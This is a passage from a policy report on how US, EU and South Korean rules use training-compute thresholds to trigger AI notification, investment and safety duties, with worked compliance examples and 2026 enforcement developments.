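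Part 850 applies to US citizens and residents, companies formed under US law, and anyone in the United States. It covers purchases of shares, loans that can turn into shares, joint ventures, new or expanded operations in China, and some stakes in foreign funds. For AI, what the investor must do depends on the system that the Chinese company develops:

| AI system | Investment |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned |
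| Trained mainly on biological sequence data, with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned at any level of compute |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations, with no ground for a ban | Notify the Treasury |
| Designed for military or intelligence use among others, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control, with no ground for a ban | Notify the Treasury at any level of compute |

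The ban on US investment starts at 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The notification threshold is 10^23, a thousandth of the usual US figure. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 1.01 × 10^23 operations, which just exceeds it. GPT-3, from 2020, would also exceed it. The low threshold suits the aim of learning where US money goes, because even a company with a modest model can be worth watching.

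The investor files the notice within 30 days after the deal closes, so the Treasury learns of the investment too late to stop it. The notice may come long before or long after any training run. To apply the thresholds, the investor needs to know how much compute the Chinese company used, and it usually has to rely on the company's own answers and whatever the company has published. By the autumn of 2026 the Treasury had received roughly 100 notices in about 21 months, across all three technologies, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The number could be low because the rule deterred investors, because few wanted to invest in China anyway, or because some failed to report.

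### Why the investment rule outlasted the AI order

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office but left Order 14105 in place. Within weeks his administration announced that it wanted to expand the investment programme, as Mondaq's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Hypersonic* (2025) reports.

One difference is that the Treasury's rule, Part 850, took effect 18 days before the change of president, while Commerce still had only a proposal for developers' reports. The Treasury's earlier start explains much of this. It issued its final rule on 28 October 2024, 446 days after the signing of Order 14105. At the same pace, Commerce would have issued its own on 18 January 2025, two days before Trump took office and too late for it to take effect under Biden.

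A finished rule can still be rescinded, however. The Biden administration also completed the AI Diffusion Rule, which appeared in January 2025 and would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Commerce never enforced it, and the export rule of November 2026 formally rescinded it. Part 850 also had a weaker legal basis than a finished rule on developers' reports would have had, because it depended on an emergency, declared in Order 14105, that Trump could have ended or let lapse.

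Order 14105's narrower purpose probably mattered more. It dealt with a single subject, and its burden fell on Americans who invested in a rival country. Order 14110 placed its reporting duty on leading US companies and also covered workers' rights and many other subjects. Trump revoked the whole order, so the revocation is weak evidence of what he thought of the reporting duty. But a narrow purpose does not guarantee success. Trump's Order 13984 dealt only with foreign abuse of US cloud services, through identity checks and a power to restrict or ban certain foreign accounts, and nearly six years later Commerce had apparently still not completed the rule.

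Support in both parties is the hardest factor to weigh. Members of Congress had proposed controls on outbound investment for years before Biden acted, which must have made the programme harder to abandon. Congress wrote it into law only in December 2025, eleven months after the change of president, so the statute cannot explain why the rule survived until then. The vote is also weak evidence of that support, because the law was part of the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year and which often includes other bills.

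The two orders differed in all of these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. It also cannot show what would have happened if Commerce had finished its rule, or if Biden had issued the reporting duty in a separate order. The simplest explanation is that Trump wanted the investment programme and did not want the AI order. The other differences may have mattered mostly because they shaped that preference.

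### A statute without compute thresholds

On 18 December 2025, Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which contains the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) in Title LXXXV. The COINS Act codifies parts of the Treasury's programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. It adds a new Title VIII to the Defense Production Act, the statute that Biden had used for developers' reports. The new provisions probably do not expire with that statute's temporary powers, because that statute's expiry clause has applied to Titles I, III and VII.

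A later president can no longer end the investment programme by revoking Order 14105, but the thresholds are much less secure. Earlier bills had largely copied the Treasury's technical tests, which Congress removed from the final text and left to regulation, according to Mondaq's *Changes To The Outbound Investment Rule On The Horizon*. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027, 450 days after enactment, to issue new rules, and Part 850 stays in force in the meantime (Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*).

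On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to drop the compute thresholds for AI. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban covered investments in any company in a listed country that develops a "Super Intelligence System", the Treasury's new name for an AI system of any size. This would include many companies that build products on someone else's model, if they "enhance or extend" what it can do. The proposal would also remove the notification category for AI. Comments were due by 7 December 2026.

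If the Treasury adopts this text, investors will no longer have to estimate a Chinese company's training compute, which they were never well placed to do. The Treasury will also stop receiving notices about investments in mid-sized Chinese developers, because those investments will be illegal.

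## US executive measures of 2026: voluntary access, an export directive and a signed accord

Compute also played no visible part in how the US executive dealt with American AI developers in 2026. After Trump revoked Order 14110, federal officials learnt about frontier models mainly by testing them with the developers' consent. The White House put this practice into an executive order in June. The Commerce Department then restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter and withdrew the restrictions 18 days later. In September, six companies signed an accord with Trump on safety controls.

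### Testing agreements with developers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models with the government, GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the evaluations.

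Such tests can show officials what a model can do, but testers cannot work out its training compute from its answers. A developer may volunteer the figure, though the published descriptions of the agreements mention no obligation to disclose it or to give notice of the next training run.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about defending government systems and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, but section 3 covers frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models.

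The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure, so a fairly small model could qualify if it was very good at hacking, and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations might not if it was poor at it. The NSA could still use compute as a first filter, but the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check. A capability test is also less useful than a compute threshold for early notice, because it cannot be run until there is a model to test.

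Under the framework, developers can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen their cyber defences.

The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If public release came a month later, the government could have the model for up to two months beforehand. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

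Section 3(b) calls the framework voluntary, and section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order has no penalties and cites no specific statute as authority for the framework, whereas Biden needed the Defense Production Act to demand reports. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. The draft also made review voluntary but allowed it to last up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives had argued that this would slow product releases.

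The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also says participants may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results. The answers would be the closest equivalent to the reports under Order 14110, but a company could refuse to give them.

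Newsday reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He is partly right, because the order gives the government a way to learn about dangerous capabilities before release but does not restore the duty to report on planned training runs, cybersecurity or large clusters.

### A framework that the public cannot read

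The administration finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. Officials presented it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August, and those companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources, so it is less certain than the text of the order.

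Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This gap is surprising if the aim is to find dangerous capabilities early, because a developer cannot recall an open model once others have copied it.

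While the government reviews a model, the framework calls for storing it securely, limiting employees' access and keeping detailed logs of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished version probably gives more reliable results, but by then the training run is usually over.

On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality. They argued mainly that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs the framework for its work on AI legislation.

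The order does not require this secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, not the framework itself. A White House official replied that the government need not broadcast everything unclassified. The secrecy makes it harder for a company that was not at the meeting to tell whether its next model would be covered. With a public compute threshold, the company could work this out itself.

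### The export directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learnt that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without an individual licence. His letter applied "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government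 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The directive was an "is-informed letter", in which Commerce tells a company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

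Section 3(c) of Order 14409 limits only what section 3 authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce was therefore able to impose a licence requirement under export law ten days after Trump signed an order for voluntary cooperation.

Mayer Brown considers the directive's legal theory new in several respects. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated access over the internet as an export, contrary to three BIS advisory opinions on cloud software from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill to grant power over remote access was still before Congress at the time. Commerce had also never used a rule aimed at particular countries' military intelligence services to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The firm accepts that the models' reported cyber capabilities gave BIS a factual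 basis for its concern.

The objection about remote access is hard to answer because the three opinions were still on the bureau's website. Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

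Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the directive but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore left Commerce's legal theory untested, and the department could use it again.

### How the directive ended

Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when he allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, in which he cited a new BIS evaluation of the risk that others would divert the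 models.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety filter. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Anthropic's own tests indicated that every other model it tried, including its less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack as Fable. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the government has not published its evidence. If the result is correct, the directive restricted one company's models for a capability that competitors' models also had.

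In return for the US lifting its restrictions, Anthropic had to agree to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick warned that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

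Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to notify it of significant ways around their safeguards, and to share threat reports before publication. The government could receive a steady flow of information this way, but only from one company and only about finished models and their misuse.

The directive may also have made other developers more willing to cooperate. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had asked for this, but no public order required it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's models off the market, though it might have agreed anyway.

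### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that its models do not break into other systems.
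2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator, whom the government does not appoint, assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord's first layer covers training directly, but the reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers includes a report to a public authority, and the published accounts of the accord don't describe one.

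Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which lawmakers or agencies could later adopt. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing, although Microsoft had agreed to CAISI testing in May. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety but did not name its members or explain what it would do.

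In an executive order on the same day, Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. If that definition has no compute figure, like the one the Treasury proposed for investments in October, it will not give a future reporting rule a numerical trigger.

### What the government learns about training runs

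None of these measures, as far as their public terms show, gives the government regular information about training runs. A developer does not have to report how many chips it has reserved, when it will start training or how many operations it expects to use. Officials might hear of a run early if the developer asks whether a model under development is covered, but the developer decides whether and when to ask. The access period is also tied to release, so a company could train a model and use it internally for months before that period began.

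Lutnick's letter shows how quickly the executive can act once it is worried about a particular model. Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos within three days of their release, but took more than ten months after Order 14110 to propose a reporting rule. The letter was faster partly because it addressed one company and involved no public comment. For the same reasons, such letters are poorly suited to regular reporting, which requires every developer to know in advance what to submit and when.

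Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical parameters, using an existing export category for newly controlled items. All developers would then know which models the government was concerned about. But the control would still govern exports, so a company that trained a model for domestic use might have nothing to report.

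## The EU AI Act: notification above 10^25 FLOP

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required a developer to notify the European Commission once it knows that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The US measures of 2026 contain no such duty. Article 51 of the Act defines the class of models, and Article 52 sets out the procedure.

The duty to notify falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. A US or Chinese company that sells access to its model in the EU has the same duty as a French one and must also appoint a representative there.

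### Two routes to systemic risk

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text as of 27 July 2026, classes a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" in two cases. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can dispute this presumption.

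The model must also be general-purpose. As a rough test, the European Commission suggests in its 2025 guidelines that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty. The criticism fits the capability test well, because "the most advanced models" change every few months. It is less convincing for the compute test, which a developer can apply with simple arithmetic, unless the developer disputes the result.

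### From the estimate to the notice

Suppose a developer settles its plan for a new model on 1 March 2027 and wants to start pre-training on 1 April. The model will have 200 billion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens. The developer adds up the operations:

| Stage | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| Generating private training data in March, including discarded samples | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training (6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion) | 2.4 × 10^25 |
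| Fine-tuning | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| Total | 3.0 × 10^25 |

The Commission expects developers to make this estimate before the large pre-training run begins, because they have to allocate their computing resources by then.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires notice "without delay" and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The developer has known since 1 March that its model will meet the threshold, so its notice is due by 15 March, 17 days before pre-training starts. It can email the notice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

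Under the guidelines, the notice should give the estimate to two significant figures, here 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer reached it, including any approximations. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could lie between 2.1 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range is above the 10^25 threshold, so the margin doesn't affect whether the developer must notify the Commission.

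The words "becomes known" make a large difference to the deadline. On a cluster that performs 10^19 operations per second, pre-training would take about 28 days, and the running total would pass 10^25 operations on 9 April. If the two weeks started only then, the notice would not be due until 23 April, with less than a week of pre-training left.

A developer might still try to put off knowing that its model will meet the threshold, for example by approving the training budget in stages. The guidelines partly address this by calling for notice when the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold, even if it hasn't made a final budget decision. However, an outsider would struggle to prove what the developer foresaw and when.

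If the developer had planned for 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it would not have to notify at first, but it would have to keep monitoring its compute, even after release. If it later decided to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would have two weeks from that decision to notify.

The guidelines do not require developers to report the cluster's location, the run's start date, security measures or test results. The AI Office encourages developers to cooperate informally during training, but the formal notice mainly shows that a large model is coming and who is building it.

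A developer that trains a model purely for research, with no plan to offer it in the EU, probably does not have to notify the Commission. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and in its guidelines the Commission expects notices from companies that train "with a view to placing the model on the market". But the Commission also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

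### What the count includes

A developer must count the compute it uses for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. If it merges existing models or starts from existing weights, it must also count the compute that produced those weights. It may leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during fine-tuning.

It may also leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which the Commission considers hard to tell apart from other public data. Read literally, this would let the imagined developer cut its total to 2.7 × 10^25 by publishing its synthetic data. That total is still above the threshold, but doing the same could bring a model just over the threshold below it.

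The Act also requires providers to document training compute, and this duty starts at a much lower level of compute than notification. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include at least the training time and the computing resources used for training, such as the number of operations, along with other required information. The AI Office can therefore request these figures for a model even if the provider never submitted a notification.

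Providers of some open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. Releasing the weights doesn't remove the duty to notify.

For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as the computation that directly updates the parameters, which excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model directly and 3 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data for it. The narrow count is below the 10^25 threshold, but the developer must use the cumulative count to check for systemic risk, and that count is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

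### Changes made by other firms

The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If another firm adapts the imagined developer's model using more than 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, it therefore becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission itself. If the firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of the legal one, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm without this information could therefore take on these duties after using a third as much compute as a firm that has it.

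The one-third test also seems to leave a gap below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24, the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it would not normally become a provider. The first would not normally have to count compute that another company used independently. Neither would notify unless the Commission found the change significant despite the small amount of compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach one third and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

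### Arguing for an exception

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. Under the guidelines, it should submit actual or forecast benchmark results and is strongly advised to add details such as the architecture, the amount of data and the training techniques. Providers that contest their classification will therefore usually give the Commission far more information than those that accept it.

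A provider cannot rely on its safeguards to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's view is that a capable model with good protections still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing. A better argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not define "most advanced" by a fixed level of capability, and it will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold.

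The imagined developer would have some chance of succeeding with this argument. Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP have been on the market since early 2025, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 could be much less capable than the leading models by 2027. The developer would need benchmark forecasts to support the claim, since an efficient developer can train a capable model with that much compute.

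Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the extra duties continue until the Commission decides. These include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, protecting it from cyberattacks and reporting serious incidents. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

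### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model into the class by its own decision in two situations. One is when a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't. The Commission can then designate the model and fine the provider, and the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition.

The duties also apply to a model below 10^25 FLOP if the Commission considers it equally capable or influential. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

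This power is likely to be used for small models trained on the outputs of much larger ones. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger model, so the smaller model may stay under the threshold and still perform nearly as well.

The provider of a model that the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria can request a reassessment six months after the designation, if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 doesn't extend this right to models classified through the compute presumption, and the Act gives their providers no other express right to a reassessment, so the imagined developer should make its case in the notice.

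### Four layers with different legal force

| Layer | What it contains | Force | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The duty to notify, the two-week limit and the 10^25 threshold | Binding | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | 250 days for the 2026 amendments |
| Delegated act under Article 51(3) | A new threshold or additional benchmarks | Binding | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three months for objections, extendable to six, plus drafting |
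| Guidelines | Counting rules, error margin and one-third test | Not binding | The Commission alone | 87 days for the first version, from the start of consultation |
| Code of practice | Ways to meet the documentation and risk duties | Voluntary | Experts draft it; the AI Office and a board of member states assess it | About nine months for the first version |

Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that disagrees with the Commission's guidelines on counting compute may use its own reading, but it then risks a fine and would have to persuade the court. The Commission could also change which models exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by revising the guidelines, for example to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, without changing the threshold itself.

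The code of practice offers ways to comply with Articles 53 and 55, which cover documentation and risk. It has no direct effect on the duty to notify, which is in Article 52. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still notify the Commission of any model above the threshold that it plans to offer in the EU.

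The code may eventually produce earlier warnings than the law does. At a meeting of the signatories, the Commission discussed a proposal for developers to estimate when their future systems might exceed the highest level of systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

### A threshold under review

The threshold remained 10^25 FLOP when the first substantive amendment of the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment, called the AI omnibus, postponed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which are a separate category. The Commission's consolidated text marks each passage that the omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 51 or 52. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* also reports that the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned.

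In July 2025, MLex reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission intended to tell member states its plan in September 2025 and preferred to handle the matter separately from its wider simplification of digital law. By April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), who expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

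The European Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act or a new figure.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary" to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. France and Germany could argue that an outdated threshold obliges the Commission to act, but "when necessary" gives the Commission considerable room to disagree. The Act sets no date for reviewing the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

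A delegated act should be a quicker way to change the law than ordinary legislation, but so far the EU has moved faster with legislation. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) records, and it was in force eight months later. The threshold did not change in that time. The omnibus had a deadline because the high-risk duties would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The threshold has no deadline, and the Commission may prefer to avoid deciding whether to change it. Raising it would free some developers from the extra duties just as the Commission gained the power to enforce them, while keeping it may bring in more models than the AI Office can examine closely.

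### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could penalise providers for ignoring it. Providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a large model on that date, and intended to release it later, were supposed to notify by 16 August 2025. Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

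Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures or a recall, and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the AI Office handles general-purpose models directly, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, that is 15% of turnover.

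The office's unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission has consulted on a draft regulation about how it will evaluate models and conduct proceedings to impose fines. The draft covers access to models through their programming interfaces, weights and source code, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

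The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, both date them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets:

- questions about safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of released models, which went to developers of some of the most advanced models;
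- questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding under Article 91. For certain AI systems, by contrast, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

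These requests asked about security, copyright and training data, according to published accounts. The accounts give no indication that the Commission was pursuing missed notifications, and the requests do not establish that any company broke the law. Arab48 reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, including some from Chinese companies. No fine against a model provider appears to have become public by early December 2026.

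The Commission has not officially named the recipients, but a headline on the Swiss news site cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them.

Even less is public about the notices. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no date for the first list. The Commission does not appear to have published one. It has also not disclosed how many notices it has received, which developers sent them or what compute figures they contain. The public also does not know whether any provider has successfully argued for an exception, or whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold. If a company releases a model that clearly took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, outsiders cannot check whether it gave notice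 or whether it did so before training began.

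## South Korea: a statute whose threshold is set by decree

South Korea's framework act on AI, often called the AI Basic Act in English, uses a training-compute threshold to determine when its safety duties apply, but leaves the figure to a presidential decree. The EU's AI Act includes the figure in the statute itself. The National Assembly passed the Korean act on 26 December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, and the act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026.

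The duties in Article 32 apply to what Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls "high-performance AI". A separate class, "high-impact AI", depends on whether a company uses a system in a sensitive field such as energy, health care or hiring. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can belong to both classes.

### Three conditions

The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations. The ministry of science and ICT, which drafted the decree, took account of foreign rules, including the US standard. But a developer whose model reaches the threshold does not automatically have any duties. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* explains that the AI must meet all three of these conditions:

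- its training took at least 10^26 operations in total;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
- it could broadly and seriously affect people's fundamental rights. The industry group BSA (2026), whose members include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI, adds their lives and physical safety.

A developer can check the first condition with arithmetic, but the other two require judgement. In the EU, a model above the threshold counts as having systemic risk unless its provider proves otherwise, whereas in South Korea somebody first has to establish that the model is also advanced and dangerous enough. The act has an article on confirming whether a system is high-impact AI, but the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists no article with a similar title for high-performance AI.

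The two extra conditions may also be open to legal challenge. *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, a summary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions only compute as the act's test for these duties. If the act contains no other test, the government used the decree to narrow a duty set by the Assembly, and a court could ask whether the act allowed that.

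### Counting the operations

The detailed rules for counting compute belong in a third instrument, a notice that the science minister issues under Article 32. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the ministry circulated a draft before the act took effect. The ministry had still not finalised the notice when BSA commented on a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the duties began.

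Under that draft, a developer counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but may leave out computation that did not substantially contribute to an actual improvement in performance. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and 8 × 10^24 for cleaning and rewriting the data with another model. The total is 1.03 × 10^26. If the developer can show that the rewritten data barely improved the model, the total falls to 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

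The European Commission's guidelines exclude specific kinds of computation, such as failed experiments. Under the Korean draft, whether computation counts depends instead on its effect, which usually only the developer has the data to determine. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define a substantial contribution.

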